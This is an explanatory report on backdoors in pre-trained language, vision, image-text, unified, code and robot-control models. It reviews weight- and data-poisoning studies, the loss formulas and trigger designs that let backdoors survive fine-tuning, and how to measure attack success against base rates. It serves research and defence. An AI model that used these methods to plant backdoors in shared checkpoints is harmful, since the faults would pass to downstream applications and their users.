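# Backdoors in pre-trained multimodal and code models

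## Pre-trained models, fine-tuning and backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On any other input, the model works as its users expect. The attacker chooses the hidden behaviour, called the payload, in advance. It might be giving every picture that contains the trigger the same label, or inserting a faulty line into a program. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first backdoor attack to 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. Some researchers call backdoors "Trojans".

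Many people now start from a model that someone else trained and adapt it to their own purpose. This raises the questions of whether an attacker can plant a working backdoor in a given kind of pre-trained model, and whether the backdoor remains after the user fine-tunes the model on their own data.

### One checkpoint, many applications

Building a model this way takes two stages, often carried out by different people. In pre-training, a developer with a lot of computing power trains a model on a very large body of data, much of it from the public internet and most of it without human labels. This produces the weights, a long list of numbers that encode general patterns in text, pictures or code. The developer may publish the weights as a file called a checkpoint. In fine-tuning, someone else downloads the checkpoint and trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as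 sorting medical scans or completing a company's code. According to *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch and often produces a more accurate model. Much of the literature calls a pre-trained model used as a base in this way a "foundation model".

Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the model they change. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Linear probing freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only a small final layer. Training a LoRA adapter is an option between these two, which keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added weights.

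Most of the sharing happens on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone with an account can upload a model. Hugging Face (2026) reports more than two million public models, but the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Popular models also have many derivatives. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba (Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000). Image generators have many derivatives too. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table, lists 38,823 derivatives of 17 base models from the image-generator company Black Forest Labs, and 37,779 of them are adapters.

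Derivatives also have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps family trees across 1.86 million models. One tree begins with a language model from IBM, which had 18 direct descendants: five fine-tuned versions and 13 quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Only two of the 18 had descendants, yet the family grew to 146 derivatives over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads to models that have gone through two or more rounds of derivation.

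These figures measure how far an altered checkpoint could spread to the models derived from it, but they are not evidence that any has done so. In *Mudjacking*, Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024) call a backdoored foundation model a "single point of failure" because several applications can inherit the same backdoor at once, even if each user's own data and training are sound. Users would not normally notice. As Wen and colleagues point out, people rarely inspect weights before loading them, and nobody can in general verify what a large set of weights will do. Newer file formats reduce the risk that a downloaded model file carries malicious software, but they don't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

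### How a backdoor works, and when it has worked

Gong (2023), in *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models*, uses traffic signs to explain how a classifier inherits a backdoor from a pre-trained encoder. An encoder turns an input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A user runs labelled photographs of signs through a downloaded encoder and trains a small classifier to map the vectors to labels such as "stop" and "yield". Suppose an attacker had altered the encoder so that any picture with a certain patch gets almost the same vector as a picture of a 60 mi/h sign. The classifier maps that vector to "60 mi/h", as it was trained to, and so mislabels a patched stop sign.

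In symbols, let *h* be the clean encoder, *h′* the altered one, *x* an ordinary picture, *t* the trigger and *r* a reference picture of the attacker's target class. The attacker wants two things:

- *h′*(*x* with *t*) ≈ *h′*(*r*), so that the trigger leads to the target class;
- *h′*(*x*) ≈ *h*(*x*), so that nothing changes when the trigger is absent.

Neither condition involves the classifier, and the attacker never touches it. In this example, though, the attacker knows what the user will build. An attacker plants a task-agnostic backdoor without knowing the later task. Making the model output a particular label is then harder, because the attacker cannot tell which labels will exist.

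Liu and colleagues describe a trigger as having a pattern and a location. An attacker inserts it into an image by overwriting some pixels, or into text by adding words at some point. In source code, the trigger is often dead code, a statement that never changes what the program does.

Clean performance, one of two measurements used to describe an attack, is the backdoored model's score on inputs without a trigger. It has to stay close to the original model's score, or the backdoored model will look broken. In one of Gong's experiments, a traffic-sign classifier got 82.27% of pictures without a trigger right when built on a backdoored encoder, and 81.84% when built on the clean one. On house numbers, accuracy was 69.32% with the backdoored encoder and 58.50% with the clean one, so a user who checked only accuracy would have preferred the backdoored encoder.

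The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. This rate can overstate the backdoor's effect, because some of those inputs would have led to the payload anyway. The base rate is the share of them on which a clean model produces it.

In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes a model to label programs "safe" or "flawed", and an attacker wants it to label every program with the trigger "safe". A tester inserts the trigger into 1,000 programs, half of them safe and half flawed. The suspect model labels 500 "safe", an attack success rate of 50%. A clean model with the same fine-tuning also labels 500 "safe", because half the programs are safe. The base rate is therefore also 50%, so the result shows no sign that the backdoor had any effect.

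If the suspect model had labelled 750 programs "safe", the trigger would have changed 250, or half, of the 500 programs that the clean model marks as flawed. This share is (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *s* is the success rate and *b* is the base rate, provided that the trigger never pushes an input the other way. With forty equally common traffic signs instead of two labels, the base rate falls to about 2.5% and the same 50% success rate gives a share of nearly 49%, which makes the attack serious.

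The clean comparison model has to receive the triggered inputs, not the originals, because a trigger may shift even a clean model's answers. For example, a patch can hide part of a sign, and an odd statement can make a program look suspicious. The comparison matters less for some payloads, such as one specific faulty statement that a clean model will hardly ever write by chance. In that case, the raw success rate is close to the backdoor's actual effect.

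### Three attackers

In weight poisoning, the attacker trains or edits the weights and then publishes the altered checkpoint. NIST uses the broader term "model poisoning". The attacker chooses how the training runs and can repeat it until the trigger works and clean performance looks right, but has no control after publication. Wen and colleagues describe these conditions for a different attack, which makes a fine-tuned model leak information about its training data. The victim continues training on clean data, out of the attacker's reach. The poisoned model must perform about as well as the original, or nobody would adopt it. The attacker leaves the model's architecture alone because users are much more likely to notice changes in the code than in the weights.

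In data poisoning, the attacker only adds examples to data on which someone else trains a model. Pre-training data from the open web can be vulnerable to this. NIST notes that some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. The attacker does not control the training and may not see the resulting model before users do. They can also poison the fine-tuning data, but an experiment that does so tests only whether a backdoor can be planted, not whether it survives later fine-tuning. If the attacker also trains the model on the poisoned examples and uploads the checkpoint, the attack is weight poisoning.

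This report does not cover attackers who only write prompts, because they change neither weights nor training data and instead look for inputs that make an unaltered model misbehave. Backdoor attacks can look similar, since they also need someone or something to put the trigger into an input. NIST observes that they are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. Comparing the suspect model with a clean one settles most doubtful cases. If both respond to the supposed trigger in the same way, there is no backdoor.

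### The model families

An image encoder turns pictures into feature vectors, which another component uses for the final task, as in the traffic-sign example. Its developers pre-train it on unlabelled pictures, using common methods such as SimCLR and MoCo. SimCLR makes altered views of each picture by cropping, flipping or rotating it, then adjusts the encoder's weights so that views of the same picture get similar vectors and views of different pictures get dissimilar ones.

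Image-text encoders add a second encoder for language. The best-known is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Training pulls the vector of an image towards the vector of its caption. A user can then classify images without further training, by checking which of several written labels has the closest vector, or can fine-tune CLIP as a classifier. Other systems connect an image encoder to a language model to generate text about an image's contents. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of BLIP-2, in which an adaptor joins two separately pre-trained parts.

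A unified model handles several kinds of data and several tasks with largely shared weights. The same network may caption a picture, answer a question about it and produce a new one. Sequence-to-sequence designs take in a complete input, such as a picture with an instruction, and generate an output sequence from it. Token-by-token designs treat text and pictures as one stream of small units, called tokens, and predict each token from those before it. Diffusion-based image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Sharing weights could help or hinder an attacker, because one backdoor might affect several tasks, but fine-tuning for one task might also disturb a backdoor meant for another.

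Code models are pre-trained on source code. Encoder-only models turn a program into a vector, which suits classification tasks such as finding defects. Encoder-decoder models take in one piece of text and write another, which suits program repair and translation between programming languages. Decoder-only models continue a program token by token, as programming assistants do. An attacker has less freedom to change code than pixels, since a program containing the trigger should still run, but a trigger made of dead code meets that condition. The payload can also do more than produce a wrong label. NIST mentions poisoned code-suggestion models that propose insecure code, which a programmer might accept and ship.

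Robot-control models, or vision-language-action models, turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *AttackVLA* (2025) lists their three main parts as a vision encoder, a large language model and an action tokenizer, which lets the model handle movements as tokens. A backdoor's trigger may be an object in the scene or a phrase in the instruction, and its payload is a physical action by the robot. All the backdoor attacks that *AttackVLA* surveyed relied on data poisoning, so evidence on altered, published checkpoints started late for these models.

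### Why fine-tuning might or might not help

There are decent reasons to expect a backdoor either to survive fine-tuning or to be removed by it. The user's data contains no trigger, so fine-tuning on it doesn't directly penalise the hidden behaviour. Backdoors in language models can last. The first weight-poisoning result dates from 2020, and NIST cites work in which backdoors persisted through users' fine-tuning and additional safety training.

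Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which may weaken a backdoor as a side effect. NIST lists fine-tuning among the methods for repairing a backdoored classifier. It also reports that in federated learning, where many participants train one model together, most backdoors disappear unless the attacker's machines keep taking part. Gong found that extra training on clean images undid a related attack, in which poisoned pre-training data made an encoder represent particular images incorrectly. The extra training did not reduce accuracy, but it required a large, manually collected set of clean images.

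A claim that a backdoor "survives fine-tuning" can refer to linear probing or to full fine-tuning. Linear probing leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so a backdoor in the encoder remains, and the attack's success depends only on whether the new classifier maps the altered vector to the attacker's intended label. Full fine-tuning over many steps is a much harder test because it also updates the encoder's weights.

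## 2020 to 2022: backdoors that outlast fine-tuning in text and image models

The early evidence that a backdoor could outlast full fine-tuning came from text models. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered the weights of BERT, a Google language model that many developers used as a base for text classifiers. They then fine-tuned every weight on clean text, as a user would, in three passes through the data. Earlier attacks on pre-trained models had worked for only a single input or had relied on the user leaving some of the weights unchanged.

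### Preparing a backdoor for later training

The attacker has to choose the weights before fine-tuning, but needs the backdoor to work afterwards. Two losses describe this problem. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does at something, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Let *B* be the backdoor loss, which is low when texts with the trigger get the attacker's label, and let *U* be the loss on the user's own task. If FT(θ) stands for the weights that the user ends up with after starting from θ, the attacker is looking for

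θ* = arg min *B*(FT(θ)), where FT(θ) ≈ arg min *U*, starting from θ.

The problem has two levels because the attacker's minimisation contains the user's entire fine-tuning run. Solving it directly would mean repeating that run for every candidate set of weights, so Kurita and colleagues considered only the user's first training step. A gradient (∇) lists how steeply a loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights a short distance against it. With a step size of η, the user's first step changes the backdoor loss by about

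−η (∇*B* · ∇*U*).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, the step size is 0.1 and ∇*B* = (2, 1). If ∇*U* = (−1, 1), the dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. The user's step moves the weights by (0.1, −0.1), which raises the backdoor loss by about 0.1. Fine-tuning has then weakened the backdoor slightly, even though the user's data never contained the trigger. If ∇*U* = (1, 1) instead, the dot product is 3 and the step lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.3, so fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor.

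Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for negative dot products and minimised

*B*(θ) + λ max(0, −∇*B* · ∇*U*),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An attacker without the user's data can estimate ∇*U* from a similar public dataset. The calculation covers only one small step, though, and a real run takes many, with gradients that change along the way.

The other technique changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each word. Fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that rarely appears in the user's data. Kurita and colleagues used rare words as triggers. Before training, they replaced the triggers' embeddings with the average embedding of ten words that indicate the target class, such as words of praise when the target class is positive reviews.

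The table gives their success rates on texts that do not belong to the target class. The clean model's rate is the base rate. "Plain poisoning" means training on triggered examples without either technique. "Faster" fine-tuning uses a step size 2.5 times as large and batches of 8 examples instead of 32.

| Task | Attacker's data | User's fine-tuning | Clean model | Plain poisoning | Both techniques |
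|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Same as user's | Standard | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Other film reviews | Standard | 4.2% | 14.5% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Same as user's | Faster | 6.3% | 39.5% | 63.1% |
| Sentiment | Other film reviews | Faster | 6.3% | 10.3% | 52.8% |
| Toxicity | Another toxicity dataset | Standard | 7.3% | 74.2% | 96.7% |
| Toxicity | Another toxicity dataset | Faster | 13.9% | 57.1% | 81.7% |
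| Spam | Same as user's | Standard | 0.4% | 97.1% | 57.8% |

With standard settings, the sentiment backdoor survived fine-tuning completely and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was much less reliable when the user trained faster. Most of the drop came from the step size. Increasing it alone reduced the backdoor's success rate to 65.0%, while changing only the batch size left it at 99.7%. Faster training is an awkward defence, since it also lowered the clean model's accuracy by two points, and on the spam task a larger step size made training break down.

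Spam was the hardest task for the attacker, even with 30 trigger words in each email. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signals in spam are too strong for a trigger to override easily. Plain poisoning succeeded 97.1% of the time, but it cut the model's score on ordinary email from 99.0 to 41.0, a drop that a user would notice.

The payload can be a subtle error. In another test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies, and the fine-tuned model classified as positive every negative sentence that mentioned one of them. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its ratings.

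### Attacks that don't depend on the task

In Kurita's attack, the attacker has to guess what task the user will fine-tune the model for. In 2021, several groups removed this requirement by targeting parts of the model that nearly every user relies on.

BERT learns by predicting hidden words in text. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) continued this training on a mixture of ordinary sentences and sentences containing a trigger, and replaced the correct answers in the triggered sentences with random words. The model learned to represent text wrongly when the trigger was present, and anything a user built on the model would inherit the fault.

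Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for ten tasks. Without the trigger, scores on seven of them stayed within 1% of a clean model's, and the largest drop was 7.7%. With the trigger, accuracy on film reviews was 51.3%, against 92.2% for a clean model on the same triggered text. On a task with three possible answers, it was 33.0%, against 83.9%. The backdoored model's scores on these two tasks are roughly those of random guessing, so the attacker can make the model useless on chosen inputs but cannot choose which label it gives.

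On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, inserting the trigger lowered the backdoored model's score to zero, but it also lowered a clean model's score from 54.2 to 32.3. A stray word can make a sentence ungrammatical, so the backdoor caused only part of the backdoored model's drop.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the hidden word with its opposite instead of a random word, the backdoor did not carry over to the fine-tuned models. They think this happened because opposites often fit the same contexts. If so, the altered training examples would have taught the model little that was wrong.

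*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) and *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gave the attacker more control by tying each trigger to a fixed output vector. BERT produces one vector that users commonly treat as a summary of the whole text, and their classifier uses it to assign a label. Shen and colleagues trained a copy of BERT to produce a vector *v* of their choice, such as a list of ones, for any text containing the trigger. As in the traffic-sign example, they also trained it to keep the original vectors for inputs without the trigger, using a frozen copy of BERT to supply those vectors.

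A simple classifier computes its scores as *Wv* + *c*, where *W* and *c* come from the user's training. Every text with the same trigger produces the same *v*, so it also gets the same label. The attacker cannot know in advance which label a trigger will give, but can plant several triggers whose vectors lie far apart. In a task with two labels, *v* and −*v* will often fall on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary. Once the fine-tuned model is in use, the attacker tries each trigger to see which label it gives.

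Shen and colleagues' eight triggers reached an average of 95% and 90% of the labels in two four-label tasks. In a nine-label task, which eight triggers cannot fully cover, they reached 67.8%, and doubling the number of triggers raised this to 82%. Other researchers later used fixed output vectors to attack code models.

### How much fine-tuning a text backdoor withstands

Success rates are hard to compare across texts of different lengths, because one trigger word may be enough in a short message but not in a long one. Shen and colleagues instead counted how many times they had to insert a trigger before the label changed. On product reviews, their triggers took an average of 1.30 insertions, compared with 2.35 for triggers made with Kurita's method. Spam was again more difficult, with averages of 5.02 and 9.30 on one set of emails.

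Most triggers worked about equally well after fine-tuning on small datasets, but they began to weaken at around 128,000 examples, and at 512,000 the backdoor no longer worked. Repeating the same data did not have this effect, as most triggers weakened at first and then levelled off over 25 passes. Shen and colleagues argue that most users would still be exposed, since most of the classification datasets they found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples. A company with a large archive of labelled text could be less exposed.

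They also tested Kurita and Zhang's assumption that triggers have to be rare. A word that occurred more than 40,000 times in the fine-tuning data still changed the label after 1.72 insertions on average. By contrast, "great" needed 8.4 insertions and "bad" needed 14.8 when the user's task was to judge sentiment. Fine-tuning seems to weaken a trigger mainly when the word matters to the user's task, and how often the word appears seems less important.

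When Shen and colleagues replaced a backdoored model's embeddings with those of a clean model, triggered text still produced the attacker's vector, because the backdoor was in the later layers, which combine information from different words. However, *Patronus* (2025) found that when an attack uses fixed vectors, the model's output vectors for triggered texts form a dense cluster, clearly separate from those for ordinary text.

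### Moving to image encoders

Zhang and colleagues also applied fixed output vectors to two image models, using small patches as triggers. They then fine-tuned all the weights on clean pictures for three tasks: sorting waste, telling cats from dogs and telling two traffic signs apart. The attack's success rate was 100% for every label, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was at least as good as a clean model's.

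This shows that a backdoor in an image model can survive full fine-tuning, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Every task had only two labels, the largest fine-tuning set had about 20,000 pictures, and Zhang and colleagues reported the best result for each label over several fine-tuning runs. Clean models can also be easy to mislead in such tasks. With one of the two clean models, a trigger found by searching for weaknesses made the fine-tuned classifier label 92.2% of cat pictures "dog".

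*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) used a real picture, the reference picture *r*, as the target instead of an arbitrary vector. This is the attack behind Gong's traffic-sign example. The full method adds a third condition to the two given there, *h′*(*r*) ≈ *h*(*r*), which keeps the reference picture's vector close to where it was. Otherwise the altered encoder might move the reference picture and the triggered pictures together to a place that the user's classifier associates with some other label.

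Jia and colleagues measured the similarity in each condition and trained the encoder to increase all three. In one test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.73% to 59.15% when they left out the third condition. It fell to 9.09% when they left out the condition on ordinary pictures, because the encoder became so poor that the classifier no longer classified the reference picture correctly.

The attack worked on the researchers' own encoders and on two published ones. Success rates were 98.9% to 100% on an encoder that Google had pre-trained and at least 99.3% on CLIP. Jia and colleagues did not have CLIP's training data, so they used a small public set of images instead.

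They also reported base rates, which varied widely. For one of their own encoders, the success rate on traffic signs was 98.64% and the base rate was 2.79%. On house numbers, the success rate was 99.14%, but a clean model gave the target label to 37.53% of triggered pictures because the target digit was the most common one. By the earlier formula, the backdoor changed the label of about 98.6% of the remaining pictures.

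Whether the attack works at all can depend on the reference picture. Three photographs of trucks, used separately, gave success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The user's classifier did not recognise the second and third as trucks, so making other pictures resemble them rarely worked. Using all three together gave a rate of 99.24%. The attacker needs to know a label in the user's task and find a picture that the classifier will recognise, whereas an attacker who uses fixed output vectors does not.

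Jia and colleagues did not fine-tune the backdoored encoder in any of these tests. They either trained a small classifier on its feature vectors or used CLIP without further training. Their near-perfect rates therefore don't show whether full fine-tuning would remove the backdoor.

### Poisoning image-text data

An attacker who can only contribute training data has less control over the result. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP-style models from scratch on three million captioned images from the web. They added a small patch to some of the images and replaced their captions with ones that mentioned the target class. Using many different captions was important because training could match a single caption to the patched images by moving the caption's vector, without affecting the image encoder. Moving the image vectors is easier when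 there are many captions.

When Carlini and Terzis classified pictures by comparing them with written labels, a backdoor planted with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, succeeded about 50% of the time. Chance would account for very little of this, since there were 1,000 labels to choose from. The trigger patch covered less than 1% of each picture. Three poisoned pairs made a model misclassify one particular picture 40% of the time, but that attack is not a backdoor because it has no trigger.

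The number of poisoned pairs seemed to matter more than their share of the data. Measured by how similar the vectors of triggered pictures became, 300 pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and three million. With 75 pairs, the effect weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. Larger models were easier to poison. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters and consistently worked on one with 30 million. These results suggest that a bigger dataset alone offers little protection, although three million pairs is far fewer than the 400 million used for CLIP.

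Carlini and Terzis also tried linear probing, training a new layer on the encoder's output with 50,000 labelled pictures. In some cases, the backdoor worked when the model classified pictures by comparing them with written labels, but not when it used the new layer. They had no explanation for this. The backdoor can therefore stop working without any change to the encoder, if the new layer doesn't connect the altered vectors with the attacker's label.

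Carlini and Terzis concentrated on the image encoder. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) found that both text and image encoders are vulnerable to poisoning, but in different ways. A user who takes only the image encoder from a CLIP-style model avoids any fault in the text encoder, but comparing pictures with written labels requires both encoders.

*CleanCLIP* (2023) proposes a way to repair poisoned models. Most of its test attacks used 1,500 poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes an attack designed to withstand both repair and ordinary fine-tuning. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, it reports near-perfect success against nineteen defences and no loss of performance on clean inputs.

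*BadCLIP++* also gives a proof that clean fine-tuning and backdoor training push the weights in compatible directions. This corresponds to the positive dot product in the two-weight example above, where the user's training strengthens the backdoor. If its assumptions hold in practice, the proof would explain why fine-tuning on clean data fails to remove the backdoor. However, the poisoning rate is thirty times the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used. The method also constrains the model's weights during training, so the attacker apparently has to run the training, not just plant pictures on the web.

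### Vision encoders inside vision-language models

Many developers now use image encoders in systems that answer questions about pictures. Liu and Zhang (2025) point out in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* that widely used systems such as LLaVA and MiniGPT keep a downloaded encoder frozen during training. A backdoor in the encoder therefore passes unchanged into the finished system, however much the developer trains the language model.

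The BadVision attack gives a picture containing the trigger almost the same representation as a target picture. The language model then describes the target picture and answers follow-up questions accordingly. Most earlier attacks on such systems could only make the model include fixed text in its answer. They also altered the language model or the connecting parts, so the backdoor did not carry over to other systems.

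Misleading a language model in this way takes more precision than misleading a classifier, because a classifier may work from a vector of 512 numbers, while a vision-language model can receive more than 40,000 from the encoder. Liu and Zhang tested two data-poisoning attacks, Carlini and Terzis's and the later BadCLIP, and neither raised the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target by more than about 0.03. BadVision changes the encoder's weights directly, and Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99%. Across eight benchmarks, its trigger caused a relative error of 77.6% in how the systems understood pictures.

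The trigger is noise too faint for people to see. Liu and Zhang first adjust it to the clean encoder so that they can plant the backdoor with only small changes to the weights. The clean encoder therefore also responds to the trigger to some degree, and a high success rate alone would not show how much the backdoor adds. They report that equally faint noise was much less effective without the backdoor.

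*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses a concept already in the picture as the trigger, so the attacker adds no patch or noise that a defender could find. But the attack assumes full control over the classifier's training, so it does not show that a backdoor in a published encoder would survive someone else's fine-tuning.

The danger is well established for developers who freeze the encoder, but less clear for those who fine-tune it too. Zhang's experiments show that a backdoor can survive such fine-tuning in simple two-label tasks, and *BadCLIP++* claims much broader resistance. Neither shows how long a backdoor would last when a developer trains an entire vision-language model on a large and varied dataset.

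## February 2023: the first test on a unified model

By 2022, researchers had planted backdoors in text models, image encoders and image-text encoders. In February 2023, Yuan, Liu and colleagues presented a poster at the security conference NDSS, *Backdoor Attacks to Pre-trained Unified Foundation Models*. They had tried to plant backdoors for both pictures and text in OFA, a unified model from Alibaba's research academy. They used OFA-tiny, the smallest of its five versions, which has 33 million parameters, while the largest has 930 million.

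### How OFA handles pictures and text

In *OFA*, short for "One For All", Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) gave every task the same form: the model receives an input and a written instruction, then writes its output one token at a time. All output tokens come from a single vocabulary of word pieces, codes for small areas of a picture, and numbers for positions within a picture. To generate a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, OFA writes 256 codes, which another program turns into pixels. Part of a ResNet, an older type of image network, turns input pictures into feature vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then processes these vectors together with the words.

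If *x* is the input, *s* the instruction and *y* the correct output, training minimises

−Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁, *x*, *s*),

which is low when the model gives each correct token a high probability. The formula is the same whether *y* is a caption, an answer or a label. To plant a backdoor, an attacker can therefore add a trigger to *x*, replace *y* with the payload and leave the rest of the training as it is.

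For image classification, the instruction is "What does the image describe?" and the output is a label such as "dog". For sentiment classification, the instruction asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. OFA has no separate layer for these labels, so it could generate text that isn't a label. Wang and colleagues prevent this by restricting the model to tokens that continue a permitted label.

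Users of BERT usually add a new classifier, but users of OFA keep its existing output vocabulary, so a backdoor in OFA might directly produce a word the attacker chose. The backdoor would still fail if the user's labels did not include that word. For example, it could not produce "airplane" if the model were restricted to the names of dog breeds.

### The attack as planned

Yuan and colleagues describe an attack in four steps. A company publishes a unified model. An attacker trains it further on data that includes pictures and sentences containing a trigger, and publishes the resulting checkpoint. A user downloads the checkpoint and fine-tunes it on clean data. Finally, the fine-tuned model produces the payload when someone gives it an input with the trigger.

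The attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and has its public pre-training data, but does not know the user's task or dataset, or even whether the user works with pictures or text. The goal is a "universal attack" that users' models inherit "across various tasks of different modalities". Yuan and colleagues explain that this is hard because an attacker who does not know the task has no obvious loss to minimise when planting the backdoor, and because triggers that work for different tasks and kinds of data are difficult to design.

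They call their method data poisoning, but the planned attack is weight poisoning, since the attacker also trains the model and publishes the checkpoint.

### The experiment and its results

The picture test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The text test used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with 67,349 for training and 1,822 for testing. In both tests, the attackers poisoned 20% of the data. The payload was the label "airplane" for pictures and "negative" for sentences.

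Yuan and colleagues tried two picture triggers. One was a small coloured square pasted into a corner. The other was a cartoon the same size as the photograph, blended into it at a ratio of 0.2, so each pixel became 80% photograph and 20% cartoon. Their trigger for sentences was a rare token inserted at a random position.

| | Blended image | Pasted square | Rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of clean model | 91.35% | 91.35% | 95.32% |
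| Clean performance of backdoored model | 91.23% | 91.68% | 94.17% |
| Base rate | 10.35% | 10.35% | 50.91% |
| Attack success rate | 96.34% | 85.13% | 100% |
| Share of the possible rise | 95.9% | 83.4% | 100% |

The last row applies the earlier formula, (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), to the published rates. For the pasted square, the result is (85.13 − 10.35)/(100 − 10.35), or 83.4%. Yuan and colleagues give only one base rate for pictures and do not say which trigger it belongs to, so both picture results use it.

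The base rates are close to what a good classifier would produce if the test included inputs already in the target class, since about a tenth of CIFAR-10's pictures are airplanes and about half of the sentences are negative. The text backdoor's 100% success rate means that the model called all 1,822 triggered sentences negative. A clean model already called 928 of them negative, so the backdoor changed about 894 labels.

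Yuan and colleagues call the pasted square "not effective" because its success rate was below 90%. That is a harsh standard, since the trigger changed more than four-fifths of the labels it could have changed. The largest drop in clean performance was 1.15 percentage points, on the text task, and clean performance rose slightly with the pasted-square backdoor. A user who checked only accuracy would have little reason to suspect any of the backdoors.

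Poisoning 20% of the data is easy for an attacker who runs the training, but much less plausible for someone who can only slip examples into another developer's data. The poster gives no results for lower rates, and an attack that works at 20% may fail at a lower rate. *You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a study with the same lead author, tested a plain white square as the trigger for an image classifier. The attack succeeded 94.19% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned, but 0.02% of the time with 1%.

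### Whether users would inherit the backdoor

Yuan and colleagues write in their poster that after fine-tuning on clean data, "the models inherit the backdoor behavior", but their experiment does not test this. They poisoned the data for two classification tasks and then measured the backdoors on those same tasks. They report no separate stage of fine-tuning the poisoned checkpoint on clean data, although this is the third step of their plan.

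The attackers also knew the task, the labels and the instruction, all of which the plan assumes are unknown. Wang and colleagues don't list CIFAR-10 or SST-2 among OFA's pre-training datasets. The experiment is therefore closer to poisoning a user's fine-tuning data than to poisoning a general-purpose checkpoint.

To test whether a fine-tuned model inherits the backdoor, researchers would fine-tune the poisoned checkpoint and a clean one on clean data for another task, then compare the two on triggered inputs. Kurita and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues in *BadPre*, had already fine-tuned their backdoored text models on clean data. For OFA, such a test could be demanding. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each version of it for 40,000 steps to answer questions about pictures, with 512 examples per step, or about 20 million examples counting repeats. Nothing in the poster indicates whether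 a backdoor would survive that much training.

The results also provide little evidence about what is special to a unified model. No trigger in one kind of data produced a payload in another, and Yuan and colleagues do not say whether any single checkpoint contained both the picture and the text backdoor. They did not test caption or picture generation either. Captioning would have been an easy place to start, because OFA uses the same instruction for it as for image classification. The model would have received the same input in both tasks, so a backdoor learned in one might well have affected the other.

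The poster shows that someone who controls the training data for a known classification task can plant a picture or text backdoor in OFA-tiny with almost no loss of performance on clean inputs. This was worth showing because OFA's shared weights and varied pre-training might have made it resistant. Yuan and colleagues describe the work as "proof-of-concept level" and the results as preliminary. They propose "model poisoning", their term for weight poisoning, as the main method for a later attack that would work for any task or kind of data. They also suggest using OFA's shared vocabulary or its instructions to connect the tasks.

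*You Are Catching My Attention* makes a claim of transfer that has a similar weakness. The attackers gave an image model a new classifier and fine-tuned it on three other datasets, where the trigger worked 100% of the time. But they had also added triggered images to the fine-tuning data. The result shows that an attacker can reuse the same trigger on a new task, but it doesn't show whether a backdoor from the original checkpoint would have survived fine-tuning without them.

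Later work addressed some of what the poster had left out. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) used weight poisoning on models that write text about pictures, without assuming knowledge of the user's task or instructions. Their payload can be as small as replacing "red" with "green" in a description of a traffic light. Like Shen and colleagues, they used a frozen clean copy of the model to keep its features for ordinary inputs close to the original ones. But they expected many users to run the model without fine-tuning it, and treated fine-tuning as a possible defence. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) did test whether backdoors survive clean fine-tuning, in robot-control models. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) extended attacks to unified models that generate images.

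### Why the blended image worked better than the square

The square trigger failed on 14.87% of triggered pictures and the blended image on only 3.66%, although both had the same payload and poisoning rate. Yuan and colleagues suspect that data augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures to make a model more reliable, caused the difference. OFA's usual settings for image classification include cropping pictures, erasing parts of them and pasting part of one picture over another (CutMix). Any of these can remove a square in the corner. The model then trains on an ordinary picture of a dog labeled "airplane" and learns nothing about the trigger. A blended image covers the whole picture, so some of it usually remains.

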